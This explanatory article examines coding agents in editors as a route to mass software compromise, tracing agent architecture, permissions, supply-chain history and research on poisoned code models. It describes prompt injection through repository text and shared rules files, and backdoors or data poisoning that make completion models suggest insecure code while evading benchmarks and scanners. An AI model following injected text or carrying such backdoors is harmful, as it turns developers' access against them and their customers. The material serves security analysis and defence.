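# AI coding agents in code editors as a route to mass software compromise

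## What a coding agent can reach, and where it can be compromised

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to finish a task set by a software developer. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and the agent inside the code editor Cursor. Since about 2024 such agents have become a normal part of code editors. They act with the programmer's own access, so they can usually open, change or publish whatever the programmer can. Security researchers worry that an attacker or a fault could make an agent act against its user. They also worry that, because a small number of companies train the models inside these agents, the same fault could affect a great many users together and then pass into the software those users ship to others. An attack that reaches its victims through software or services they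 already trust is called a supply chain attack, and coding agents are near the start of the software supply chain.

### From a request to a release

A customer of an accounting program might complain that invoices from the last days of December show the wrong year. To fix this, the developer opens the project in a code editor, a program for writing and searching source code, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or one of the JetBrains editors. Most editors accept extensions, add-ons that usually come from a marketplace and often update automatically. The coding agent may itself be an extension. The project's files and their history are stored in a repository, which is often public and open to outside contributions. Part of the program is kept outside the repository, in dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote and that the project downloads when it needs them. The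 main public registry for JavaScript offers more than a million packages.

The developer corrects the faulty line, runs the project's tests and records the change in the project's history as a commit. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person or program must accept before it takes effect. A colleague reads it and merges it. The merge starts an automated build, in which a server fetches the code and its dependencies, runs the tests again, packages the result and, in many projects, publishes it with a stored key. Customers' machines then update to the new version, often without anyone's approval.

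Nobody between the developer and the customer checks everything. The colleague reads the changed lines but not the dependencies, the build server runs whatever the build file specifies, and the customer trusts the publisher's name. So anyone who can act as the developer has a fair chance of getting malicious code to customers.

### Completion, chat, agent

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, completion tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested code based on the text around the cursor. From 2022 to 2024, chat assistants such as ChatGPT wrote code in conversation. Since 2024, agents have read files, run commands and browsed the web themselves.

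The boundaries are rough. *The third era of AI software development*, by Truell at Cursor, doesn't count chat as an era and defines the third as agents that work for hours on their own cloud machines. Habits changed quickly. Truell reports that Cursor had about 2.5 completion users for every agent user in March 2025, and two agent users for every completion user by early 2026.

The move from completion tools to agents matters for security because an agent can choose what it reads and act on it. With a completion tool, the editor selects some nearby text and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent, which *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines as a language model running in a loop with access to tools, can explore the project as the task requires. It therefore reads material that nobody chose to show it, and it may act before anyone has checked. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point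 out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a user can discard bad text from a manipulated chatbot, whereas a manipulated agent may already have run a malicious command.

### One session, step by step

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program that feeds the model text and carries out its requests. Most of the agent's ability comes from the model, and the harness can be very small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching example whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. With a commercial model, the program solved 8 of 10 test tasks. According to *Harness Engineering*, the reported benchmark scores for one research harness of about 100 lines are in the same range as those for products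 a thousand times its size.

Suppose the developer gives the invoice bug to an agent. The harness first assembles a long text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this text contains at OpenAI: general instructions for the model, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which actions need approval, standing instructions from the developer or the project, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. The harness sends all this to the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers.

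The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the project for the word "invoice". The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it on the developer's machine, under the developer's account, then appends the output to the text and sends all of it back to the model. Next the model requests a file, then an edit, then a test run, then perhaps another edit. The harness adds the file's contents and any error messages from the tests to the text as well. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks fixing failing tests into six such steps, but Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Agents in a terminal and agents in an editor share this loop, according to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026).

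The model keeps no record between calls, so the harness has to resend the relevant history each time. This growing text contains the developer's request, the provider's rules, test output and any comment a stranger left in a source file. Liu and colleagues describe it as "a single token stream" (tokens are the fragments models divide text into), with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

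In Codex, each message carries a role, the roles have an order of priority, and tool output has its own type. But the model receives these labels as more input, and the text format does not enforce the priority. Whether a stranger's comment gets less weight than the developer's request depends on how the model learned to treat the labels. Prompt injection occurs when the model fails to make this distinction and treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

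### What the developer's permissions cover

Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* gives the most concrete inventory of what an agent running on a developer's own machine can reach. GitLab's file tools stay inside the repository and skip files that the project has marked to be ignored, where developers often keep passwords, but shell commands can open files anywhere. The agent can also read the session's environment variables, apart from three named tokens. These variables are settings that running programs can read, and they often include keys to databases and cloud services. The agent can also make network requests and start other programs.

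The agent needs one source file and the test suite to fix the invoice date. On a typical machine it can also reach the rest of the company's source code, the developer's login keys, and any cloud account she has signed in to, and it can use her permissions to push code or publish a package. Restoring the files in the editor does not undo a push to a remote repository, a change to cloud infrastructure, a deployment, or a financial transaction, all of which Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* gives as examples of actions that are hard to reverse.

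A coding agent starts with the developer's full access, and harnesses restrict parts of it. Anthropic confines Claude Code's write operations to the project folder, though the agent can read outside it. Users can have it ask before every edit and command. In the mode that is now the default in the terminal and VS Code, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Codex has a sandbox that limits file and network access, but Bolin explains that it covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers must supply their own protection. VS Code's sandbox allows outgoing network connections unless someone configures it otherwise.

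### Products and model families

Anthropic writes in its documentation that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The two are easy to confuse when one company makes both. A model family is one developer's successive models of various sizes, which share training data, methods and often flaws. Model families do not correspond one-to-one with products.

Copilot is the clearest example of one product that offers several model families. GitHub's published list of Copilot models in May 2026 had 22 entries, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and GitHub itself. GitHub's two, Raptor mini and Goldeneye, are fine-tuned OpenAI models. Including those two, half the models on the list originated with OpenAI. Copilot can also pick the model automatically, so developers may not notice which family generated their code.

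A single model family can also run inside many editors. GitHub (2026) added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to Copilot in September, making it available in VS Code, Visual Studio, Xcode, Eclipse and the JetBrains editors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 joined Copilot in June, and Cursor offered the same model in its competing editor (*Claude Fable 5*). Harnesses also run inside other developers' products. GitHub (2026) now runs its own harness inside JetBrains editors, and the open-source system OpenHands can host Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI interchangeably.

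Counting editors is thus a poor way to judge a company's exposure, because teams using three different editors may all depend on one model, and teams sharing one editor may use models from four families. How concentrated the profession's use of models has become is a separate, empirical question.

### Four places where compromise can enter

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. For mass compromise, sorting them by point of entry is more useful, because the point of entry largely determines who could cause the harm, how far it spreads at once and who can repair it.

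The material the agent reads is the easiest to tamper with. The lowest attacker on Maloyan and Namiot's scale can only place content in a repository or publish a web page, and has no access to anything private. Malicious text on an obscure page might affect one developer, but text in a popular dependency, or in a file of coding rules that people copy from project to project, could reach everyone whose agent opens it. The owner of the page or repository can delete the text once somebody notices it, but copies elsewhere remain. Only the makers of harnesses and models can make agents less likely to follow similar text in the future.

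Tampering with the harness, or with another extension installed beside it, is harder but brings a larger reward. The attacker needs a flaw in the product, a stolen publishing account, or a malicious add-on that people willingly install. An extension can do anything VS Code itself can do, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, and a user who trusts an extension's publisher also trusts the publishers of any extensions it depends on. A malicious update reaches everyone who has the extension as fast as their editors fetch it. Repair can also be quick. The publisher can issue a fix, and once Microsoft has verified that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the marketplace and VS Code then uninstalls it from users' machines. Neither step recovers keys that an attacker has already copied.

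The provider's release and update process, which delivers the models, their instructions and their settings, is another point where an agent can be compromised. An intruder, an employee or a mistake could introduce a harmful change there while the model itself remained sound. Nothing on the developer's machine would need to change. In the arrangement Bolin describes, OpenAI's server controls the top-priority message that the model receives. A harmful change could reach every user of the service. GitHub (2026) suspended Claude Fable 5 across all of Copilot on a single day, June 12, 2026, after an announcement by Anthropic. According to the notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, access was later restored. GitHub reported a loss of access and not a tampered model, but a harmful change could spread as fast. Default settings also affect which customers receive a new model. Copilot's business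 customers got GPT-6 Astra automatically unless an administrator had opted out, whereas GitHub (2026) required an administrator to switch on Claude Fable 5.1. Customers and resellers can turn a model off, but fixing the release process is up to the provider.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. A fault in them is a model-level compromise. An outsider might cause one by data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. An insider could do it more directly. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, appears. Even if nobody plants anything, training can produce misalignment, a tendency to take actions that the developer and users did not want. Every product that runs the model inherits the fault, whatever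 the editor or company, and models that others fine-tune from it may inherit it too. Only someone who can retrain the model can remove the fault. A developer that has published the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

Only a fault in the weights is model-level in the strict sense. Prompt injection arguably exploits a weakness of models too, since Liu and colleagues got their attacks to work with both Anthropic's and Google's models behind the editor, and they blame the architecture. But if the model were replaced with one from another family and nothing else changed, a backdoor in the old weights would be gone, while the injected text would still be in the repository, where the new model may follow it as well, and a malicious extension would keep working. The switch would also remove a fault in the provider's release process, but that kind of fault is easier to repair. A provider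 that has shipped the wrong settings can restore the right ones because a sound model still exists. If the weights are bad, there may be no sound version to return to, since earlier models of the family may have learned from the same data.

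## 1984 to 2024: trusted tools, software monocultures and shared updates

A software tool can pass a fault on to its successors even after its makers have deleted every trace of the fault from the source code, the version of a program that people can read. Programmers knew this decades before language models. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture to describe a compiler he had corrupted. A compiler translates source code into a binary, which a machine can run.

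### A compiler with clean source code

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old compiler to build the new one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless consequence of this practice. To add support for the vertical tab, an invisible character, a programmer writes its numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source, builds the compiler once, and then replaces the number with the character's symbolic name. The number is no longer in the source, but it remains in the binary, which passes it on to every compiler it builds.

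Thompson used the same method to plant a backdoor. He altered the compiler so that when it compiled Unix's login program, the result accepted a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After one build, he could delete them from the source, and the login program would still accept his password even though its source and the compiler's were clean.

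Thompson concluded that reading a program's source cannot show that it is safe if the tool that built it may be corrupt. He used the compiler as an example, and wrote that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs. A coding agent is such a program, though its output is mostly source code, which a colleague can read.

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test takes a suspect compiler binary, A, and its published source, s. The tester first checks that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s. She then compiles s with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting compiler differs from A as a file, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as A does, because both come from s. She then uses this new compiler to compile s again.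 If A contains no hidden code, the output should match A bit for bit. Hidden code in A would cause a mismatch, unless T contained hidden code with the same effect. An ordinary defect in one of the compilers can also cause a mismatch.

Wheeler's method needs one independent compiler, T, only for an occasional check, so T can be slow and nobody has to use it for daily work. This is much easier than persuading half the profession to give up the popular compiler, and outsiders can run the check after release. But the method requires readable source code from which someone else can rebuild the binary exactly. A language model's weights have no such source, and no outsider can repeat a commercial model's training run and compare the resulting weights bit for bit.

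### The case against a Windows world

Thompson's example was one deliberately corrupted tool. By the early 2000s, many security researchers were more worried about unintentional flaws in ordinary software, because so many machines ran the same product. In computing, a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, showed the danger. Nimda appeared in September 2001 and Slammer in January 2003. In August 2003, Blaster infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

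Six weeks after Blaster, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) drew on this experience to make an argument about Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that power grids, air traffic control, food distribution and banking all ran on networked computers, so whatever could stop the computers could stop them too. Computers were also becoming more numerous and more powerful. If attackers could misuse a constant fraction of them, they estimated, the computing power available to attackers would double every ten months. (This is slightly inconsistent with the paper's other figure for the growth, 2.7 times a year, which would mean doubling in about eight and a half months.) Most of the new machines belonged to people with no training in security.

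The central premise of Geer and colleagues is that two kinds of attack can harm a whole society: an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as the computers behind an emergency number, and a cascade, in which each captured machine attacks others. A government can protect a unique target with guards and backups, but it cannot do this for millions of home computers, and backups do not stop a cascade anyway. A spare machine protects against a random breakdown, but if it has the same hole as the original, the same worm will infect it. Only machines that differ will survive. According to the paper, the worms Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because their writers had to guess very little about the machines they were targeting.

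The rest of the paper applies this to Windows, which by one estimate made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft kept its position by tying its applications to its operating system so tightly that customers could not leave. They added that this made the code more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. Their figure for the number of flaws is weak because they did not count any. They took estimates that Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, squared the ratio, and concluded that one should assume 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Their evidence on patching was better. Microsoft had issued a patch about every six days that year, and careful operators delayed patches for fear of breaking something. The patch for the flaw that the Slammer worm used had been available for six months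 when the worm struck.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" concluded that competition policy had become part of security policy. It recommended that governments make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer its office software on other systems, and that no operating system run on more than half the machines in government or in any critical industry. The paper said this cap would "moot monoculture risk", but it did not show how it arrived at the 50 percent figure.

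The publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about Microsoft throughout the American antitrust case. The group's introduction is more hostile to Microsoft than the paper is. But the idea also had support elsewhere. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003), though sceptical, mentions that the research firm Gartner was also telling organisations to run other systems for some purposes. Dan Geer, the paper's lead author, lost his job at the consultancy @Stake, which did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved.

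### What uniformity saves

In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft objected to Geer's argument mainly because of cost. Companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a firm with custom applications would have to rewrite them for each system it adopted. Airlines, he pointed out, do not buy many types of aircraft to guard against a design fault in one. He also thought that computers were less uniform than they looked, because two offices with the same operating system may have different firewalls and antivirus software. He compared this to living things, which share much of their basic chemistry but differ in their defences.

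Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, used the same example in a 2004 public debate with Geer. Southwest Airlines flew a single type of plane and accepted the risk that regulators might ground it, according to an audience member's notes, chd (2004), in *USENIX '04*. Regulators grounded one model of that type, the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2019, but Southwest kept flying because most of its 737s were older models.

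Buyers mostly agreed with Microsoft, and three years after the paper Windows still had 97 percent of the desktop. After Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines, the airline's head of information security, Andre Gold, considered whether to diversify. He told eWeek in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that the decision "came down to economics", since each additional system needs its own specialists.

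That does not settle whether the buyers were right, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in February 2004 on his blog, Freedom to Tinker. A popular product attracts more attackers, and a worm aimed at it finds new victims more often. Felten called this extra risk the "monoculture penalty". Buyers who know about the penalty will lean towards rarer products, so a market might correct itself, or buyers might rationally accept the penalty because compatibility is worth more to them. But someone who adopts the popular product also raises the penalty for its existing users, and has no reason to take this harm into account, so buyers will choose the product more often than is good for them collectively. Felten added that a monopolist behaves differently from a firm under competition, and that engineers might find ways to reduce the risk while keeping compatibility. None of Felten, Geer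 or Aucsmith tried to estimate whether the penalty outweighed the benefits.

Charney's best argument was about Slammer. As eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (2004) reported, the worm infected a tiny fraction of one percent of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic slowed the whole network. If so few machines can do this, Charney said, the world would have to diversify "not into two but into millions" of systems. An attacker facing only two systems could also prepare for both. This is a good reply to the 50 percent cap. Slammer was also poor evidence for the paper's thesis about the desktop, because it attacked Microsoft's database software, which most Windows users did not run. Perry Metzger, a co-author of the paper, answered from the audience that diversity could help against worms without curing everything.

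Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, still held in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that monocultures were dangerous, but he now saw three flaws in the argument. First, nominally identical computers are on different networks with different defences and patches, which is why the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that ordinary administrators look after. Third, little diversity is available, since a choice between two operating systems offers far less variety than the hundreds of types of potato in South America.

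The US Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and in October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University convened experts to consider the risk. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), separates attacks by what they exploit. Uniformity helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because a few experts can set up one configuration well and copy it everywhere. It makes attacks that exploit programming errors in the product worse. Variety is a disadvantage against attacks that exploit trust between machines on the same network, because an intruder needs to break into only one machine to reach the others and, if they all differ, can pick the weakest. By this reasoning, a company whose programmers use four different coding agents limits the damage from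 a fault in any one of them but also gives an attacker four products to try.

The experts advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed that attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes, although they had no data on this. They also wanted artificial diversity, in which each copy of a program differs in ways its user never notices. Microsoft was already building some into Windows Vista, which placed key data at different memory addresses on each machine so that attackers could not predict them. Geer told eWeek that he felt vindicated. By then he focused less on Microsoft. He argued that an organisation could either embrace uniformity and manage one consistent risk or avoid uniformity to survive, and complained that most did neither and relied on cleaning up afterwards.

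### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Both sides of the debate mostly assumed that products written by different people would have different flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested a version of this assumption in the 1980s. Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes commission several programs from one specification, run them together and use the output that most of them agree on. The safety of this arrangement depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, and each fails once in a thousand cases, any given pair will fail together about once in a million.

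For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, from which ambiguities had been removed in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

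Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed at once. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, written across the country at Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. By chance, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once.

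The joint failures regularly involved programs from different universities, so shared schooling does not explain them. The difficulty of the problem explains more. Several students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, and more than one forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, an assumption that fails when the computer rounds the numbers. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these shared faults.

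Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience. They concluded that several versions are less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused the critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no practical amount of testing can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

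The result concerns accidental faults, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which several systems fail. Still, it shows that the number of authors or companies behind a set of programs cannot be treated as the number of independent safeguards. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. If one model family writes them all, there is little reason to expect the programs to be more independent than those written by 27 separate students.

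### Flaws in shared components

By the 2010s, software uniformity extended beyond operating systems. Geer and Corman, in *Almost Too Big to Fail* (2014), cited estimates that developers assembled more than 90 percent of modern applications from other people's components, increasingly open-source ones. Two competing companies' products could therefore contain the same flaw without either company having written it.

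OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's web servers, is such a component. A version released in March 2012 contained an error, later named Heartbleed, that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. Attackers could not use the error to run commands, but the memory could contain passwords and the server's secret keys. The monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million web servers were exposed, a little over one in six of those using encryption. Two groups, at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon, found the error independently, and it became public in April 2014, 25 months after the release. A small correction came out at once, but nobody could tell which keys had leaked, so operators also had to replace keys and certificates, and users had to change passwords.

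Writing on the website Lawfare, Geer described Heartbleed as a warning of what would happen in a true monoculture, since even a component with a fractional share of one side of the market had caused substantial costs. He restated his old argument in its most general form, that only monocultures make mass exploitation possible and all other failures are "merely local tragedies". Schneier on Security's *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (2014) quotes his argument that errors are unavoidable at any reasonable pace of innovation, so whatever people rely on must be possible to update in the field, and its owners should exercise the update mechanism regularly.

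Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging component Log4j, showed how hard it can be to get a fix to every program that needs it. The flaw dated from 2013 and let attackers run their own code by getting a program to log a specially written piece of text. That code had whatever access the program had. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, and it became public in December. Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages in the main public registry for Java, about 8 percent of the total. Most depended on Log4j indirectly, through one or more other packages, and many companies did not know they had it. Log4j's maintainers published a fix quickly but had to release three more that month, and each affected product then needed its own update. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade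 or longer. It also reported that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw.

In both cases, someone had made an honest mistake, and an attacker still had to find and reach each vulnerable machine. Firewalls, unusual configurations and prompt patching all helped protect machines, as Schneier's remarks on the Storm worm suggest.

### Attacks and accidents through the update channel

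An automatic update removes most of those obstacles, because the customer's machine is set up to accept it and the firewall lets it through. Installing updates promptly is good practice against a flaw like Heartbleed, but the customers who do so are also the first to receive a bad update.

SolarWinds, a Texan company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion often holds administrative passwords for the systems it monitors. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside SolarWinds by September 2019. They put a program on the build server that swapped one source file for an altered copy while Orion was being compiled, then restored the original when the build had finished. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own valid signature. Because the altered file was not in the company's source repository,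 a reviewer would have seen only clean source code, as with the compiler Thompson corrupted.

Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 of them installed one. The intruders exploited this access at only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, by the White House's count in early 2021. Their restraint probably helped them stay hidden. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. SolarWinds issued clean versions, and the government ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. Neither step removed intruders who had already moved to other systems, so victims had to search their own networks for them. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, which applies Wheeler's idea to a whole product.

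The XZ backdoor took longer to plant. XZ Utils is a small set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes, and one tired volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 that person released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands with full administrative rights through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely. An essential part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so people who read the repository would again have missed it.

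The release could have reached an enormous number of systems, but it had entered mainly test versions of Linux distributions when the backdoor was found. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the release, and the distributions went back to an earlier version. Freund found the backdoor by chance, not through anyone's defences. He was measuring the performance of a database at the time and would have had no reason to look if the backdoor had been faster.

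CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that large organisations install on their computers to detect intrusions. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike caused an outage, with no attacker involved, by sending out a small file of new detection settings that did not match the input the program was written to handle. Windows machines that received the file crashed, then crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters had to stop work.

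CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, whereas Log4Shell went undetected for eight years and the SolarWinds compromise for nine months. The faulty file was an accident, so nobody was trying to hide it. But the affected computers could not start and therefore could not download a correction. In many cases a technician had to delete the file from each computer by hand, and some organisations needed more than a week to recover. Some customers had set their machines to stay one version behind as a precaution, but this did not help because the setting applied to new versions of the program and not to the files of detection settings. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers control over when to accept them.

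A staged release would have done much less against SolarWinds, where the altered updates behaved normally for months. Staging limits damage when a fault is noticeable early. The publisher needs an independent way to check updates for hidden faults before shipping them.

### Where the comparison with crops fails

The five cases support one half of the 2003 paper's argument. In each, a single mistake or intrusion exposed many organisations that had done nothing wrong, and running more copies of the same software would not have protected them. The cases do not support the paper's focus on market share. None of these products ran on most of the world's computers in the affected version, and the most disruptive event reached fewer than 1% of Windows machines. A rule limiting each supplier to half the market would have prevented none of the five. It mattered more who the customers were, how much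 access the software had, and whether all copies changed on the same day.

The debate over software monocultures borrows its terms from farming, and the comparison is partly sound. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) recalls that more than 70 percent of American farmers grew the same variety of corn in 1970, and that a blight destroyed over 15 percent of the North American crop. Rosenzweig wants US agencies to buy from more than one supplier, and discloses that his consulting firm has had clients with an interest in the matter. The near-uniform crop suffered a serious but not total loss, much as the Storm worm missed most Windows machines.

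The first flaw in the comparison is that people who write malicious software choose popular targets, as *Risks of Monoculture* points out, whereas a blight does not decide to attack corn because corn is common. This makes uniformity more dangerous in computing than in a field. But an attacker can also study a second system after the first. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, posted to a mailing list in August 2003, the security researcher Crispin Cowan wrote that variety protects against random, independent faults, but that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. Running two systems also costs the defender about twice as much. Geer accepted the contrast between random faults and deliberate attack but drew the opposite lesson in *A Rubicon*, where he argued that only mechanisms without a common way of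 failing can stop a cascade. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Cowan's estimate is for two systems, and each further system that is really different adds to the attacker's effort, though also to the defender's costs.

A resistant potato plant survives when its neighbour rots, but computers depend on each other, so an uninfected machine may still go down because an infected one has its password or has flooded the network. At the 2004 debate, an engineer from Google complained that a single Windows attack could swamp his company's Unix servers.

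Identical copies of a program can be protected and repaired together, which has no real equivalent in crop monocultures. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of one application share the work of watching for attacks, so that the first to detect one alerts the rest. A publisher can also fix every copy within hours by sending out one correction. This is the strongest argument for uniformity, but the SolarWinds backdoor and the CrowdStrike file reached their victims in the same way.

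It is still uncertain how much protection a given amount of diversity provides. The Air Force workshop found in 2007 that there was no principled way to measure diversity, and Coffman and Gearhart (2019) still described reliably measuring its effectiveness as a challenge.

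## 2020 to 2024: completion tools and the first warnings

The completion tools of 2020 could only suggest code. But their models were trained on thousands of public repositories, most of them written by strangers, which gave attackers a possible way to influence code in projects they could not access.

### Teaching a completion model to give bad advice

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, were the first to show that someone could poison a code completion model so that it recommended insecure code. They trained two models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was their own version of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in a Visual Studio extension, and the other was based on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a little over 100 million weights.

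Schuster and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. The stronger one has access to the model itself, perhaps through a server where a company trains it, and can train it further on bad examples, which they call model poisoning. The weaker one can only do data poisoning, by adding files to a public repository and waiting for the model's developer to collect them. Developers often picked repositories by their number of stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Stars are a poor reason to trust a repository's contents, since anyone can give one and several websites claimed to sell them.

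Schuster and colleagues taught the models to recommend mistakes that programmers already make, such as using an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible or an obsolete protocol for secure connections. They could also target a single project, whose files the poisoned model recognised by their typical text. In three tests on real projects, the GPT-2 model gave the insecure option a probability of 2 to 6 percent before poisoning. After model poisoning, the probability was at least 98 percent in the targeted project and below 1 percent in others. The model's accuracy on ordinary suggestions fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so a standard benchmark would have given little reason for suspicion. The existing defences that the researchers tried were largely ineffective.

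The researchers did not attack a product in use, and their models were tiny by current standards. The three tests also assumed the stronger attacker. In a larger set of tests, model poisoning still worked, but its effect varied more. It typically raised the model's confidence in the insecure option from under 20 percent to between 30 and 100 percent.

Later attacks in the research literature disguise insecure code well enough to get past automatic scanners, AI-based detectors and human readers, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own defence looks for structures that a model keeps producing in response to different harmless requests, then checks whether they are vulnerable. It was right more than 97 percent of the time on 117 models and needs no access to a model's weights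 or training data. But the user has to name the kind of vulnerability to look for, so an attacker who chose an unusual one might escape detection. From October 2025 on, researchers also ran poisoning experiments on much larger models.

### Copilot's bad habits

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Two months later, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested how often it suggested insecure code when nobody was attacking it. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program that a careless programmer could easily complete in an insecure way, and requested up to 25 completions for each. About 40 percent of the 1,689 usable programs were vulnerable, as were 39 percent of the suggestions Copilot ranked highest.

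Copilot ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to continue code in the most likely way, which is not always the safest. For example, Copilot often suggested storing passwords with a method that had once been considered secure and was still common in old code. Pearce and colleagues thought Copilot had learned such patterns from public repositories but could not inspect its training data to confirm this.

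Their best evidence for imitation came from varying the code around a single database task. With the original code, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. Adding a safe database function to the same file lowered this to 0 of 18, while adding an unsafe one raised it to 17 of 18. A project that already contained unsafe code was therefore likely to get more of it. Naming a well-known Python programmer as the file's author lowered the count to 4 of 25, and naming Pearce raised it to 11 of 24. With so few completions per variation, these smaller differences may be due to chance.

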